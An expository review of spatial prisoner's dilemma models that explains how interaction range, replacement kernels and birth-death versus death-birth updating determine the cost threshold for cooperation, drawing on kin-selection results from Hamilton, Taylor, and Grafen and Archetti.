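# Interaction range and competition range in the evolution of cooperation in spatial prisoner's dilemma games

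## The spatial prisoner's dilemma and its two neighbourhoods

Evolutionary game theory studies natural selection when an individual's reproductive success depends on what others do. Much of the field concerns cooperation, which is behaviour that lowers the actor's reproductive success and raises someone else's. Selection should remove such behaviour, yet organisms from microbes to humans cooperate. One proposed explanation is that if individuals stay put and their offspring settle nearby, cooperators end up living among cooperators and receive much of the help that cooperators give.

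The spatial prisoner's dilemma is the standard family of models for examining that idea. Each individual occupies a site, plays a game with some of the others, and competes with some of the others for sites for its offspring. In social versions, "reproduction" means copying a successful neighbour's behaviour, but the mathematics is the same. Early models used one neighbourhood for both the game and the competition. Later models separated them, and the highest cost at which cooperation can spread depends on how the two neighbourhoods are related.

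### The donation game

The usual game is the donation game, a simplified prisoner's dilemma. A cooperator pays a cost c to give its partner a benefit b, with b greater than c. A defector does nothing. The payoffs to the individual in the left-hand column are:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | b − c | −c |
| Defector | b | 0 |

If b = 3 and c = 1, two cooperators earn 2 each and two defectors earn nothing, so everyone does better in a cooperative population. But an individual that switches from cooperation to defection gains 1, whatever its partner does.

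In a well-mixed population, where everybody is equally likely to meet everybody else, that difference decides the outcome. If 60% of the population cooperates, the average cooperator earns 0.6 × 3 − 1 = 0.8 and the average defector earns 1.8. If 10% cooperates, the figures are −0.7 and 0.3. The gap is always c. The replicator equation, which describes selection in a very large population, turns the gap into a rate of change. Writing x for the fraction of cooperators and f for the average payoff of each type,

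dx/dt = x(1 − x)(f(C) − f(D)) = −c·x(1 − x).

The right-hand side is negative whenever both types are present, so cooperators die out from any starting mixture and the average payoff falls to zero.

### How clusters help

Now arrange the individuals in a ring, or cycle, where each one plays with the neighbour on either side and receives the average of the two payoffs. Suppose that one long stretch of the ring cooperates and the rest defects. With b = 3 and c = 1, the payoffs on either side of the border are:

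| Second-last cooperator | Last cooperator | First defector | Second defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

At the border between cooperators and defectors, the first defector exploits the last cooperator and earns more than that cooperator. The second defector has nobody to exploit and earns nothing, while the second-last cooperator earns the most. Which way the border moves depends on which of these four compete when a site becomes free.

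Stretches like this form even if payoffs have no effect on reproduction, because offspring settle beside their parents. *Evolutionary graph theory* (Ohtsuki, Pacheco and Nowak, 2007) estimates the strength of this effect for a large random network in which offspring can settle on any of g neighbouring sites. An individual and its neighbour share a common ancestor, and hence a type, with probability 1/(g − 1); otherwise the neighbour is in effect a random member of the population. With four neighbours and 10% cooperators overall, an average of 40% of a cooperator's neighbours cooperate, compared with fewer than 7% of a defector's. At b = 3 and c = 1, both types then earn 0.2 on average, whereas defectors would earn 1 more than cooperators if all neighbours were random members of the population.

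Spatial reciprocity is the advantage that cooperators gain when local reproduction places them next to other cooperators. Cooperators and defectors with equal average payoffs may still not be equally successful, because each individual on a network competes with particular others nearby, and a cooperator may have raised those competitors' payoffs.

On a square lattice each individual has four neighbours, or eight if diagonal ones count. Nowak and Sigmund (1999), in *Games on Grids*, work through two simple shapes with eight neighbours. Along a straight front between the two types, a cooperator has five cooperating neighbours and three defecting ones, while a defector has three cooperating neighbours. In the donation game their total payoffs are 5b − 8c and 3b, so the cooperator earns more if b exceeds 4c. In a two-by-two block of cooperators surrounded by defectors, each cooperator earns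 3b − 8c. A defector outside the block has at most two cooperating neighbours and so earns at most 2b, which means the cooperators earn more than every defector only if b exceeds 8c. A small cluster needs a higher ratio of benefit to cost because more of its members are exposed to defectors.

### Two questions, two kernels

Every model of this kind has to specify who plays with whom and who can replace whom. It specifies each with a kernel, which is a table of weights.

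The interaction kernel w gives, for each individual i, the share w(i,j) of its games that it plays with individual j. The weights for each individual sum to 1. If s(j) is 1 when j cooperates and 0 when j defects, the payoff of i is

Π(i) = −c·s(i) + b·Σ w(i,j)·s(j),

where the sum runs over all the others. An individual pays for its own cooperation and collects the benefit in proportion to the cooperation around it.

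The replacement kernel e gives the weight e(i,j) with which the offspring of i are candidates for the site of j. These weights also sum to 1. Both kernels give each neighbour a weight of 1/2 on a cycle with nearest neighbours only, and 1/4 on a lattice with four neighbours. Neither kernel needs a cutoff distance. In *Long-range prisoner's dilemma game on a cycle*, Bahk, Baek and Jeong (2018) let every player play and compete with every other, and the weights fall off as a power of distance, with separate exponents for the game and for competition.

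The letters follow *Games on graphs* (Allen and Nowak, 2014). *Social evolution in structured populations* (Débarre, Hauert and Doebeli, 2014) instead uses e for interaction and d for dispersal, so readers must convert the notation when comparing formulas across papers.

There is no general reason for the two kernels to match. *Spatial effects in social dilemmas* (Hauert, 2006) includes the example of yeast that secretes an enzyme to turn its surroundings into food, which cells that make no enzyme can also eat. The food spreads by diffusion. The distance between daughter cells and their mothers is a separate matter, and a current or stirring could change it much more or much less than it changes the spread of food.

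The relation between interaction partners and competitors matters even in populations without spatial structure. Hauert and Miękisz (2018) show this in *Effects of sampling interaction partners and competitors in evolutionary games* with a small change to the well-mixed model, in which each individual plays with k random partners. In the altered version, two individuals about to compete for a place also play each other, and only the remaining k − 1 partners are random. A cooperator facing a defector therefore adds b/k to its rival's average payoff, which raises the defector's advantage from c to c + b/k. With b = 3, c = 1 and k = 4, the advantage rises from 1 to 1.75.

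### From payoff to fitness

Payoffs affect evolution through fitness, which weights each individual's chance of reproducing. Bahk and colleagues set fitness to exp(ωΠ), where Π is the payoff and ω is the selection strength. At ω = 0, the game has no influence and the population drifts at random. At ω = 0.02, an individual that earns 1 more than a rival has about 2% higher fitness. At ω = 5, its fitness is nearly 150 times the rival's.

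Most exact results hold for weak selection, the limit in which payoffs change reproductive success only slightly. In this limit exp(ωΠ) is approximately 1 + ωΠ, so the choice of formula hardly matters. Ohtsuki and colleagues work in this limit because any one game contributes only a little to an individual's success in life, and because the mathematics becomes solvable. The second reason is probably why the field adopted the approach. When selection is weak, local reproduction alone determines how the types are arranged in space, to a first approximation, so a theorist can calculate the clustering while ignoring the game and then work out which type the game favours. Simulations are needed to test whether the results also hold under strong selection.

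### What it means for cooperation to be favoured

In a finite population without mutation, one type eventually takes over. A type's fixation probability is the chance that a single individual of that type, in a population otherwise made up of the other type, leaves descendants that take over. If the game has no effect, this chance is 1/N in a population of N, because every individual is equally likely to be the ancestor of the whole future population.

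Selection can be tested by whether a single cooperator's chance of taking over the population exceeds the neutral value of 1/N, or whether it exceeds a single defector's chance of taking over a population of cooperators. In what follows, cooperation is favoured when it passes the second test. The cost threshold is the value of c/b below which cooperation is favoured, and many papers report its inverse, the critical benefit-to-cost ratio. For the donation game on the large networks that Ohtsuki and colleagues analysed, both tests have the same threshold under death-birth updating, in which a random individual dies and its neighbours compete for the site.

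With mutation, neither type disappears permanently, so the natural measure is the average share of cooperators over a long time. Allen and Nowak count cooperation as favoured in that case if the share exceeds one half. The two definitions agree when mutation is rare, because the population then almost always consists of one type and only occasionally switches to the other. For example, if N is 100 and a lone cooperator takes over with probability 1.1% and a lone defector with probability 0.9%, the population spends 1.1/(1.1 + 0.9), or 55%, of its time cooperative.

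This is a modest standard. In that example, a lone cooperator's line still dies out about 99 times in 100. "Favoured" describes only the direction in which selection shifts the odds, and under weak selection that shift is always small in any single contest between two competitors.

### Nowak and May's lattice and the persistence of cooperators

In 1984 Robert Axelrod put players of a repeated prisoner's dilemma on a grid, where they imitated their most successful neighbour. The best-known early result came in 1992, when Martin Nowak and Robert May showed that cooperators could survive alongside defectors on a lattice even when the game was not repeated and nobody could punish a defector later. In their model, every individual plays once with each neighbour, and then each site goes to the highest scorer among its owner and the owner's neighbours. All sites update simultaneously, and the rules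 are deterministic.

A straight front between cooperators and defectors in the donation game shows how this rule produces coexistence. With eight neighbours, the front advances into the defectors' territory if b exceeds 4c. It retreats only if a defector at the edge outscores the cooperators one row behind the front, who earn 8b − 8c, which requires b to be below 1.6c. Between those values the front does not move, so both types persist.

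Nowak and May used slightly different payoffs: 1 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection and for a cooperator who meets a defector, and a variable temptation for a defector who meets a cooperator. As Nowak and Sigmund recount, most starting configurations led to lasting coexistence of cooperators and defectors over much of the range of payoffs, in frozen or chaotic patterns. For temptations between 1.8 and 2.0, the share of cooperators settled at about 32%, whatever the starting share.

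Cooperators go extinct in the well-mixed case, whereas here they persist at a stable 32%, which is still a minority. Cooperators can persist indefinitely without being the more common type, and a population in which cooperation is favoured may not keep a lasting mix of the two types. Evilsizor and Lanchier (2015), in *Evolutionary games on the lattice*, proved that under death-birth updating on a line, with nearest neighbours, cooperators win outright for some prisoner's dilemma payoffs at which defectors always win in a well-mixed population.

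The survival of cooperators on a lattice can also depend on details that have little to do with the shape of either neighbourhood, such as the timing of updates. Bernardo Huberman and Natalie Glance objected in 1993 that defectors can take over in a case where Nowak and May had found coexistence, if sites update one at a time in random order. Kirchkamp (1995), in *Spatial Evolution of Automata in the Prisoners' Dilemma*, simulated hundreds of payoff combinations and found the objection correct for most of them when players judged behaviour by the latest payoffs alone. When players used a longer memory of payoffs, random timing made almost no difference.

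### One neighbourhood or two

In Nowak and May's model, individuals played with the same neighbours whose sites they could capture, and much of the later work kept that assumption. In Hauert's model, for instance, individuals "interact and compete only within their respective local neighborhood".

Kirchkamp was among the first to separate the two neighbourhoods, using an interaction radius for the game and a learning radius for imitation. With the interaction radius held at 1 on a small lattice, the range of payoffs that supported mutual cooperation shrank gradually as the learning radius grew from 1 to 10, at which point everyone could copy anyone. Widening the interaction radius while the learning radius stayed fixed had the same effect. Players in those runs could respond to a neighbour's earlier moves, so the result does not carry over directly to a one-shot donation game. A few years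 later, Shaked, Eshel and Sansone (1999), in *The emergence of kinship behavior in structured populations of unrelated individuals*, analysed a population of imitators and found that players using a strategy safe from invasion must treat neighbours as if they were relatives, to a degree that depends on the radii of the neighbourhoods.

Two claims from this work appear to conflict. The first, made by Bahk and colleagues, is that interaction and competition "should have different length scales" for social behaviour to evolve. They cite Débarre and colleagues, who argue that social behaviour evolves when the benefit of living next to other social individuals outweighs the cost of competing against them. If an individual competes with exactly the neighbours it helps, the cost cancels the benefit.

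The second claim is that cooperation does best when the two neighbourhoods are identical. Ohtsuki and colleagues reached this conclusion by giving each population one network for the game and another for replacement. Any difference between the networks raises the benefit-to-cost ratio that cooperation needs, and if they share no links, cooperation is never favoured.

Both claims rest on weak-selection mathematics for much the same models, so it would be surprising if they contradicted each other. The apparent conflict more likely comes from the word "competition", which includes the effect of the update rule in the first claim but refers only to the replacement kernel in the second. Under birth-death updating, a fit individual reproduces and its offspring replaces a random neighbour. Weak selection then never favours cooperation unless cooperators can benefit themselves, even when the interaction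 and replacement kernels differ. For this reason, Allen and Nowak call the first claim's explanation in terms of scales incomplete.

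## How the update rule sets the range of competition

The update rule determines who dies and who reproduces. Together with the replacement kernel, it also determines who loses when an individual does well. The effective competition range is the distance between two individuals when one's reproductive gain is the other's loss. It is measured here in replacement steps, where one step goes from an individual to another that its offspring could replace. The range is one step under birth-death (BD) updating and two steps under death-birth (DB) updating. With weak selection, this difference determines whether cooperation can be favoured.

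### One step of each rule

Both rules change one site at a time and keep the population size constant. Once everyone has played the game, BD has two events:

1. One individual in the whole population reproduces. An individual with twice another's fitness is twice as likely to be the one.
2. The offspring replaces a neighbour of its parent, at random according to the replacement kernel. The neighbour's own fitness makes no difference.

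DB reverses the order and moves the effect of fitness to the other event:

1. One individual dies. Everyone is equally likely to be the one, whatever their fitness.
2. The neighbours of the empty site compete to fill it. Each one's chance is proportional to its fitness multiplied by its replacement weight.

If all individuals had the same fitness, the two rules would be the same process, as Allen and Nowak note. When selection is weak, local reproduction therefore produces the same clusters under both rules, so a cooperator has the same expected number of cooperating neighbours. Any difference in whether cooperation evolves must come from competition.

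### The border on a cycle

This is easiest to see on a cycle with nearest neighbours. The descendants of a lone cooperator form an unbroken block, so the population changes only at the block's two borders. Ohtsuki and Nowak (2006), in *Evolutionary games on cycles*, used this property to calculate exact fixation probabilities. They summed the payoffs from the two neighbours. The payoffs below are averages, but cooperation needs the same benefit-to-cost ratio in both cases.

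| Second-last cooperator | Last cooperator | First defector | Second defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| b − c | b/2 − c | b/2 | 0 |

Under BD, the border moves only if one of the two individuals beside it places an offspring on the other side. Each does so in half of its reproductions, so their relative payoffs determine which way the border tends to move. The last cooperator earns b/2 − c and the first defector earns b/2, so the defector always leads by c. Raising b does not help the cooperator, because it receives b/2 from the cooperator behind it and gives b/2 to the defector in front, which raises both payoffs equally. The second-last cooperator may have the highest payoff, but its offspring can replace only other cooperators.

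Under DB, the border moves only if one of the two individuals beside it dies. If the last cooperator dies, the second-last cooperator, with payoff b − c, competes for the site with the first defector, with payoff b/2. If the first defector dies, the last cooperator, with payoff b/2 − c, competes with the second defector, with payoff 0. In both contests, the cooperator's payoff minus the defector's is b/2 − c, so the border tends to move in the cooperators' favour if c is below b/2.

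With b = 3 and c = 1, that lead is 0.5. If fitness is exp(ωΠ) and ω is 0.02, the lead raises a cooperator's chance of winning the empty site from 50% to only 50.25%. But the advantage accumulates as the border moves. In a population of 100 with these values, a lone cooperator is about 2.5 times as likely to take over as a lone defector. Under BD, in the same game, a lone defector is nearly eight times as likely to take over as a lone cooperator.

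The simple border calculation leaves out very small blocks. A lone cooperator has no cooperating neighbour and earns −c, and a block of two has no interior. Ohtsuki and Nowak's exact DB condition accounts for these cases by requiring b/c to exceed 2 + 4/(N − 4) in a population of N. This threshold is 2.67 for 10 individuals and 2.04 for 100.

They also analysed a rule called imitation, in which a random individual keeps its own type or copies a neighbour's, with probabilities proportional to the fitness of the individual and its two neighbours. In a large population, this rule favours cooperation only if b/c exceeds 4. An individual beside the border between cooperators and defectors now competes for its own site, so some of the competition is between adjacent individuals and some is between individuals two sites apart. Cooperation therefore requires a higher b/c than under DB but is still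 possible, whereas under BD it always fails.

### One-step and two-step competition

Débarre and colleagues showed that the same distinction holds on any network that looks the same from every site and has a symmetric replacement kernel. They asked which individuals lose when a payoff makes individual i more successful at one of the two events.

Under DB, a fitter i wins more of the empty sites that it can reach. The losers are the others who could have filled those sites. The share of the loss that falls on individual j is

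Σ e(i,k)·e(j,k),

where the sum runs over all sites k. Because the kernel is symmetric, this is also the probability that two replacement steps starting at i end at j.

Under BD, a fitter i produces more offspring, each of which takes a neighbour's site. Site j's share of the loss is e(i,j), the probability of moving from i to j in one step.

Choosing the parent from the whole population, as BD does, produces the shorter range of competition, one step, even though every individual then competes with all the others to reproduce. If i becomes fitter, everyone else becomes slightly less likely to reproduce. Everyone also becomes slightly less likely to lose their site to one of those others, and on a symmetric network the two changes cancel. The only net effect is that i has additional offspring, which take the sites of its neighbours.

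On a cycle, one replacement step leads to each neighbour with probability 1/2. Two steps lead back to the start with probability 1/2 and to each of the individuals two sites away with probability 1/4. On a square lattice with four neighbours, two steps lead back to the start with probability 1/4, to each of the four diagonal sites with probability 1/8, and to each of the four sites two places away in a straight line with probability 1/16. They never lead to an immediate neighbour.

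Allen and Nowak express these ranges as a comparison of payoffs. BD favours cooperation if a cooperator's average payoff exceeds that of individuals one replacement step away, and DB favours it if that payoff exceeds that of individuals two steps away. A cooperator has difficulty outscoring its immediate neighbours because it helps them.

### Fecundity and survival

So far the payoff has affected only fecundity, the chance of producing the offspring that fills a site. It could equally affect survival. A model of this kind might choose the parent at random and then let its neighbours' payoffs determine which of them dies. The range of competition is then as follows:

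| | Payoff affects fecundity | Payoff affects survival |
|---|---|---|
| BD | One step | Two steps |
| DB | Two steps | One step |

Payoff has a similar effect on competition when it changes survival under DB as when it changes fecundity under BD, because in both cases it acts on the first event. A high payoff that keeps i alive under DB harms the neighbours whose offspring would have taken its site, while a high payoff that makes i reproduce under BD harms the neighbours its offspring replace. In both cases, i gains at its neighbours' expense in proportion to the replacement kernel.

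Survival under BD matches fecundity under DB for a similar reason. Suppose the last cooperator on a cycle reproduces. Its two neighbours then compete to avoid being replaced. They are the second-last cooperator, with a payoff of b − c, and the first defector, with a payoff of b/2. The same two individuals compete to fill the last cooperator's site when it dies under DB.

The names of the rules are therefore misleading. Grafen and Archetti (2008), in *Natural selection of altruism in inelastic viscous homogeneous populations*, argue that the order of birth and death has no biological significance of its own, and that the important distinction is whether payoffs affect a choice among the whole population or among a few neighbours. When they let payoffs affect both events, the conditions for cooperation were identical under BD and DB, and the benefit needed for a given cost was roughly twice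 that needed when payoffs affected only the local choice. Biologists will find it more useful to know whether help gives neighbours more offspring or longer lives, and how sites become vacant, than to know which event comes first in a simulation.

Débarre and colleagues went further and divided the benefit and the cost between the two events. Let λ be the share of the benefit that affects the second event. For the donation game on a large cycle, their general condition reduces to

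λb/2 > c.

The part of the benefit that affects the first event of an update does not help cooperation evolve. Under DB, if half the benefit raises neighbours' fecundity and the other half helps them survive, the cost threshold falls from 1/2 to 1/4. How the cost is divided makes no difference here, because a loss of fecundity has the same effect as an equal loss of survival.

If offspring can replace their own parent, the condition for cooperation depends on which event the cost affects. In one example, the cost is 0.15b, and moving from an individual to a random interaction partner and then taking one replacement step leads back to that individual a third of the time. Without self-replacement, cooperation is favoured in a large population if at least 45% of the benefit affects the second event. If a third of offspring compete for their parent's own site, the threshold is still 45% when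 the whole cost affects the first event, but it rises to 60% when the whole cost affects the second.

The same mathematics covers spite, behaviour that harms both the actor and others. Spite requires a small population and evolves more easily when the harm affects the first event, which is death under DB. Selection under DB would thus tend to favour a behaviour that shortened neighbours' lives but increased their fecundity. It is hard to think of a species that does this, and the result is probably best read as showing that "help" is too broad a category for these models.

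In simulations, the share of lone cooperators whose descendants took over matched the theory's formula, both on a lattice where each individual has three neighbours and in a population divided into groups of three. The simulations ran 10 million invasions for each set of parameters and kept selection very weak, as the derivation requires.

### Local competition and the value of helping relatives

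Biologists had studied the same balance between clustering and competition long before in kin selection, the theory of how selection acts through effects on relatives. In 1964 W. D. Hamilton suggested that altruism might evolve in "viscous" populations, where offspring stay near their birthplace and so have relatives as neighbours. But these offspring also compete with their relatives for places to breed.

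Taylor (1992), in *Altruism in viscous populations*, worked out how the two effects balance in a population divided into patches of n breeding females. In the simplest, asexual version, an altruist gives up c offspring to add b offspring to her patch's total, and these b offspring are shared equally among all the patch's females, including herself. The mothers then die, each offspring stays on the patch with probability p, and the offspring then on the patch compete for the n breeding places.

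Taylor added up the effects on the altruist's inclusive fitness, which counts every offspring gained or lost in proportion to its relatedness to her. If R is her average relatedness to offspring born on her patch, the total is

−c + bR − p²(b − c)R.

The first two terms are the lost offspring and the help to relatives. The last term is the effect of competition. A fraction p of the b − c additional offspring stay local, and a fraction p of those they displace are also local and have relatedness R.

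Relatedness itself depends on how many offspring stay. Two offspring born on the same patch have the same mother with probability 1/n. Otherwise they are related only if both mothers were born there, which has probability p². Hence

R = 1/n + ((n − 1)/n)·p²R.

Substituting this into the inclusive fitness removes both R and p from the condition, so altruism spreads only if b/n > c. This means the altruist's own share of the benefit, b/n, must exceed her cost, c, and the help she gives others doesn't affect whether altruism spreads.

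Suppose b = 3, c = 1, each patch has four females and 90% of offspring stay. Average relatedness on the patch is then 0.64, and the help is worth 1.91 to the altruist in inclusive fitness, well above its cost of 1. But the added competition subtracts another 1.03, for a total of −0.12. More movement would reduce both competition and relatedness, leaving the threshold unchanged.

Taylor developed this model after David Wilson and two colleagues had simulated females on a grid who helped their neighbours and whose offspring settled nearby. By Taylor's account, the threshold for altruism was the same as in a fully mixed population, however little the offspring moved. In the same year, Taylor proved a similar result for lattices of one, two or three dimensions in *Inclusive fitness in a homogeneous environment*. He distinguished genetic closeness, which favours helping a neighbour, from competitive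 closeness, which works against it. The two balance exactly if all sites are alike and the number of individuals they can support is fixed.

Taylor identified several limits to this cancellation. If a site can support more individuals when more offspring arrive, the additional offspring displace fewer others. The timing of help also matters. If each female's k young help one another just before they disperse, the condition is still b/n > c, but the benefit is spread over kn young. With n = 4 mothers, k = 10 young each, b = 5 and c = 1, altruism spreads even though the altruist's own share of the benefit is only 0.125.

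Another approach includes competition in the measure of relatedness. *Genetic relatedness in viscous populations* (1994) shows that Hamilton's rule, which compares the cost with the benefit multiplied by relatedness, still gives the right answer if relatedness is measured relative to local competitors. A neighbour then has a relatedness of zero if it is only as closely related to the altruist as those competitors are.

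### Circles of compensation

Taylor's result is difficult to apply to DB. In his models, the offspring of different parents compete for empty sites, which is two-step competition, and the benefit of helping neighbours disappears. Competition is also two-step under DB, but cooperation can be favoured.

Grafen and Archetti resolved this with circles of compensation. When the population size is fixed, others must lose as much as a recipient of help gains. The recipient's 1-circle consists of the individuals one replacement step away, weighted by the probability of reaching them. The 2-circle consists of those two steps away, and so on. The value of helping a recipient is the actor's relatedness to that recipient minus the actor's average relatedness to the circle that bears the loss.

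Relatedness and competition cancel at one particular range, called the balancing circle, which depends on how much generations overlap. If a fraction q of adults survives each time step, the two balance when the 1-circle bears 2q/(1 + q) of the loss and the 2-circle bears the rest. For example, if half the adults survive, the 1-circle must bear two-thirds of the loss. The balancing circle is the 2-circle when all adults die together, as in Taylor's models, and the 1-circle when only one individual dies at a time.

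| Life cycle | Range at which the effects cancel | Range of competition through fecundity | Value of helping a neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults die together | Two steps | Two steps | None |
| One change at a time, BD | One step | One step | None |
| One change at a time, DB | One step | Two steps | Positive |

The values in the table are for large populations. In finite populations, entries of "none" become slightly negative. Overlapping generations help cooperation because surviving parents live beside their offspring, which makes neighbours more closely related for a given amount of movement. Whether a two-step range of competition favours cooperation therefore depends on the life cycle that created the relatedness.

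Grafen's *An inclusive fitness analysis of altruism on a cyclical network* lists every gain and loss for a cooperator on a cycle that gives b to each of its two neighbours and loses c for each. The table applies his formulas to a population of 100 with b = 3 and c = 1. It gives effects as changes in the expected number of descendants, scaled to account for only one site in 100 changing at each step.

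| Distance from the cooperator | Relatedness | Effect on each individual under DB | Effect on each individual under BD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −c = −1 | −b − 2c = −5 |
| 1 | 0.941 | b/4 = 0.75 | b + c = 4 |
| 2 | 0.882 | c/2 = 0.5 | −b/2 = −1.5 |
| 3 | 0.825 | −b/4 = −0.75 | 0 |

There are two individuals at each distance except zero. When both are counted, the effects under each rule add up to zero. Weighted by relatedness, they add up to about +0.06 under death-birth (DB) updating and −0.12 under birth-death (BD) updating.

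Grafen's explanation of these totals relies on relatedness falling by almost the same amount with each additional site of distance. Under BD, a helped neighbour gains at the expense of the individuals on either side of it. These are the cooperator itself and the individual two sites away from the cooperator, so their average relatedness to the cooperator is the same as the neighbour's. The gain and the losses therefore cancel, and the condition does not depend on b.

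Under DB, when a cooperator dies, its two neighbours compete for its site. Both are equally related to the cooperator and have received equal help, so the help gives neither an advantage. The help matters only when a neighbour competes for the site on its far side, where its rival is three sites from the cooperator. Half the benefit is therefore wasted, which is why the condition compares c with b/2. Ohtsuki and his coauthors had likened the number of neighbours to an inverse measure of relatedness. Grafen rejects that analogy because relatedness between neighbours on a large cycle is close to 1 and the factor of one half comes from competition.

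It would be natural to conclude that competition over three steps must be better still for cooperation. Grafen and Archetti's calculations for 576 individuals do not bear that out. They measured the value of a benefit to one neighbour relative to an equal benefit to oneself, with both compensated over the same number of steps:

| Neighbours per individual | Two-step compensation | Three-step compensation |
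|---|---|---|
| 2 (cycle) | 0.490 | 0.334 |
| 4 | 0.243 | 0.198 |
| 8 | 0.120 | 0.162 |

On a cycle, a walk of three steps often ends at an immediate neighbour, but a walk of two steps never does unless an individual replaces itself. With eight neighbours, two-step and three-step walks cover much the same area, and the longer range is better for cooperation. The number of replacement steps is therefore an imperfect measure of range, and it also matters who occupies the sites where those steps end.

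### Is the cancellation exact?

Whitlock and Van Dyken (2011), in *Altruism in viscous populations revisited*, found that the cancellation in Taylor's patches is exact only under a restrictive condition. The benefit of an altruistic act is divided among the females actually present on the patch, but relatedness depends on the patch's effective size, which is the size of an idealised patch that would lose genetic variation at the same rate. If a few females produce most of the offspring, for instance, the effective size is smaller than the number of females, and offspring on the patch are more closely related than one would expect from that number.

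Taylor's result requires the two sizes to be equal, which Whitlock and Van Dyken say is uncommon in nature. When the effective size is the smaller of the two, altruism can evolve even if the altruist does not recover the fitness she gives up, and it evolves more easily when offspring move less. This restores part of Hamilton's original suggestion.

The objection is a good reason not to treat exact cancellation as a law about real populations. It does not affect the BD result on a symmetric network, where all individuals have the same expected reproductive success without selection and the replacement kernel determines both relatedness and competition. Local competition is also important in Whitlock and Van Dyken's analysis, but they dispute that it removes the whole benefit of helping relatives.

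### When competitors also play each other

Hauert and Miękisz explain the difference between the rules more simply. Under BD, individuals tend to compete with the same neighbours they play with, so a cooperator directly helps its competitors. Under DB, the neighbours of an empty site compete to fill it, and they often do not play each other.

At the border between cooperators and defectors on the cycle, the last cooperator under BD gives b/2 to the defector it competes with. Under DB, the contestants for an empty site are two places apart and give each other nothing. In the well-mixed model with k partners, playing one's competitor increased the defector's advantage from c to c + b/k. On the cycle, where k is 2, the last cooperator also gives its competitor b/2 under BD, but it receives b/2 from the cooperator on its other side, so the defector's advantage is only c.

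Hauert and Miękisz tested the idea on the snowdrift game, in which a cooperator benefits from its own effort and two cooperators split the cost. In a well-mixed population, cooperators and defectors coexist in this game. With four partners and a cost-to-benefit ratio of 0.3, as they define it, cooperators make up 70% of that population if competitors do not play each other and 50% if they do. In simulations on a 100-by-100 lattice, DB produced more cooperation than the well-mixed model without games between competitors. BD produced more than the well-mixed model with such games, but less than the model without them when costs were high. Much of the harm that spatial structure appears to do to cooperation in this game may therefore come from comparing spatial populations with a well-mixed model in which competitors do not play each other.

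For the donation game, the explanation works less well as a general rule. How often DB competitors play each other depends on the network. On a large random network they almost never do. On a square lattice with four neighbours they never do, but they share some partners. With eight neighbours, a contestant for an empty site may play up to half of the other sites around it. If games between competitors were decisive, cooperation should need a higher benefit on this lattice than on a random network with eight neighbours. Yet the exact weak-selection threshold for a large population is the same on both, because it depends on the number of neighbours and not on whether they are linked. The links that make competitors play each other also change how cooperators cluster, and the threshold calculation must include both effects.

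## The cost threshold when both neighbourhoods coincide

If every individual plays with exactly the neighbours it competes with, a single kernel describes both processes. In a large population under death-birth (DB) updating, the cost threshold is then 1/k, where k is the number of neighbours. Allen and Nowak derive this threshold using random walks. Their method covers any network that looks the same from every site, if the weight from i to j equals the weight from j to i.

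### Shared ancestry along a random walk

The derivation starts with a population in which the game has no effect. An offspring inherits its parent's type with probability 1 − u, where u is the mutation rate, and otherwise takes one of the two types at random. Two individuals are identical by descent if no mutation has occurred on either line of descent from their common ancestor. Such a pair always has the same type, while any other pair has the same type with probability 1/2. If two individuals are identical by descent with probability q and one of them cooperates, the other therefore cooperates with probability (1 + q)/2.

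We can measure how q falls with distance using a random walk that moves between sites with the kernel's probabilities. Let p(n) be the chance that a walk of n steps ends where it started, and q(n) the chance that the individuals at its two ends are identical by descent. For a walk of zero steps, p(0) = q(0) = 1. Without self-replacement, p(1) = 0. If the k neighbours have equal weights, p(2) = 1/k, because only one of the k possible second steps leads back to the start.

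Going back one birth connects the two quantities. With probability p(n), the two ends are the same individual. Otherwise one of the two is younger, and the pair is identical by descent only if the younger was born without mutation to a parent that is identical by descent to the older. The parent's site is one step further along, so

q(n) = p(n) + (1 − u)[q(n + 1) − p(n)q(1)].

The subtracted term removes the walks that had returned to their start after n steps, which the first term already covers.

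Over very long walks, p(n) averages 1/N and q(n) averages Q, the chance that two individuals picked at random are identical by descent. (On a cycle with an even number of sites, p(n) keeps alternating between 0 and about 2/N, but the average is all that matters.) Putting these averages into the equation gives (1 − u)q(1) = 1 − NuQ, and substituting that back gives

q(n) = (1 − u)q(n + 1) + NuQ·p(n).

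If mutation is rare, almost everyone is identical by descent, so Q and q(n + 1) are close to 1. To a first approximation,

q(n) − q(n + 1) = u(Np(n) − 1).

The table applies this to populations of 100 and shows the chance, as a multiple of u, that the two ends of a walk are *not* identical by descent.

| Steps | Cycle | Lattice, four neighbours | Lattice, eight neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
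| 1 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| 2 | 98 | 98 | 98 |
| 3 | 147 | 122 | 109.5 |

The first three rows depend only on p(0) and p(1), so they would be the same for any symmetric network of 100 sites without self-replacement. The shape of the network first matters at the third step. Shared ancestry is slightly more likely over two steps than over one because a two-step walk sometimes ends at the individual it started from.

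### From ancestry to payoffs

With weak selection and rare mutation, cooperation is favoured if the game raises a cooperator's chance of reproducing more than its chance of being replaced. Let f(n) be the average payoff of individuals n steps from a cooperator, so f(0) is the cooperator's own average payoff, and let ω be the selection strength.

Under birth-death (BD) updating, the cooperator reproduces with probability (1/N)[1 + ω(f(0) − F)], where F is the average payoff in the population. Its neighbours' offspring replace it with probability (1/N)[1 + ω(f(1) − F)]. F cancels when the second probability is subtracted from the first, so cooperation is favoured if f(0) > f(1).

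Under death-birth (DB) updating, every individual dies with probability 1/N, regardless of payoff. The individuals competing for an empty site are two steps apart, so the cooperator reproduces with probability (1/N)[1 + ω(f(0) − f(2))]. Selection favours cooperation when this exceeds the probability of death, which requires f(0) > f(2).

An individual n steps away cooperates with probability (1 + q(n))/2, and its game partners, one step further on, cooperate with probability (1 + q(n + 1))/2. Its average payoff is therefore

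f(n) = ½[b − c − c·q(n) + b·q(n + 1)].

Substituting this into the two comparisons gives

BD: b[q(1) − q(2)] > c[q(0) − q(1)]

DB: b[q(1) − q(3)] > c[q(0) − q(2)].

### Why the BD threshold is negative

For 100 sites, the table gives q(0) − q(1) = 99u and q(1) − q(2) = −u. The BD condition becomes −b > 99c, which no positive b and c can satisfy. For a population of N it is

c/b < −1/(N − 1).

A negative threshold means that selection favours the act only if it benefits the actor directly. Even an act that cost nothing would be at a slight disadvantage, because a cooperator does not receive its own help and so has one fewer cooperator helping it than its neighbours do.

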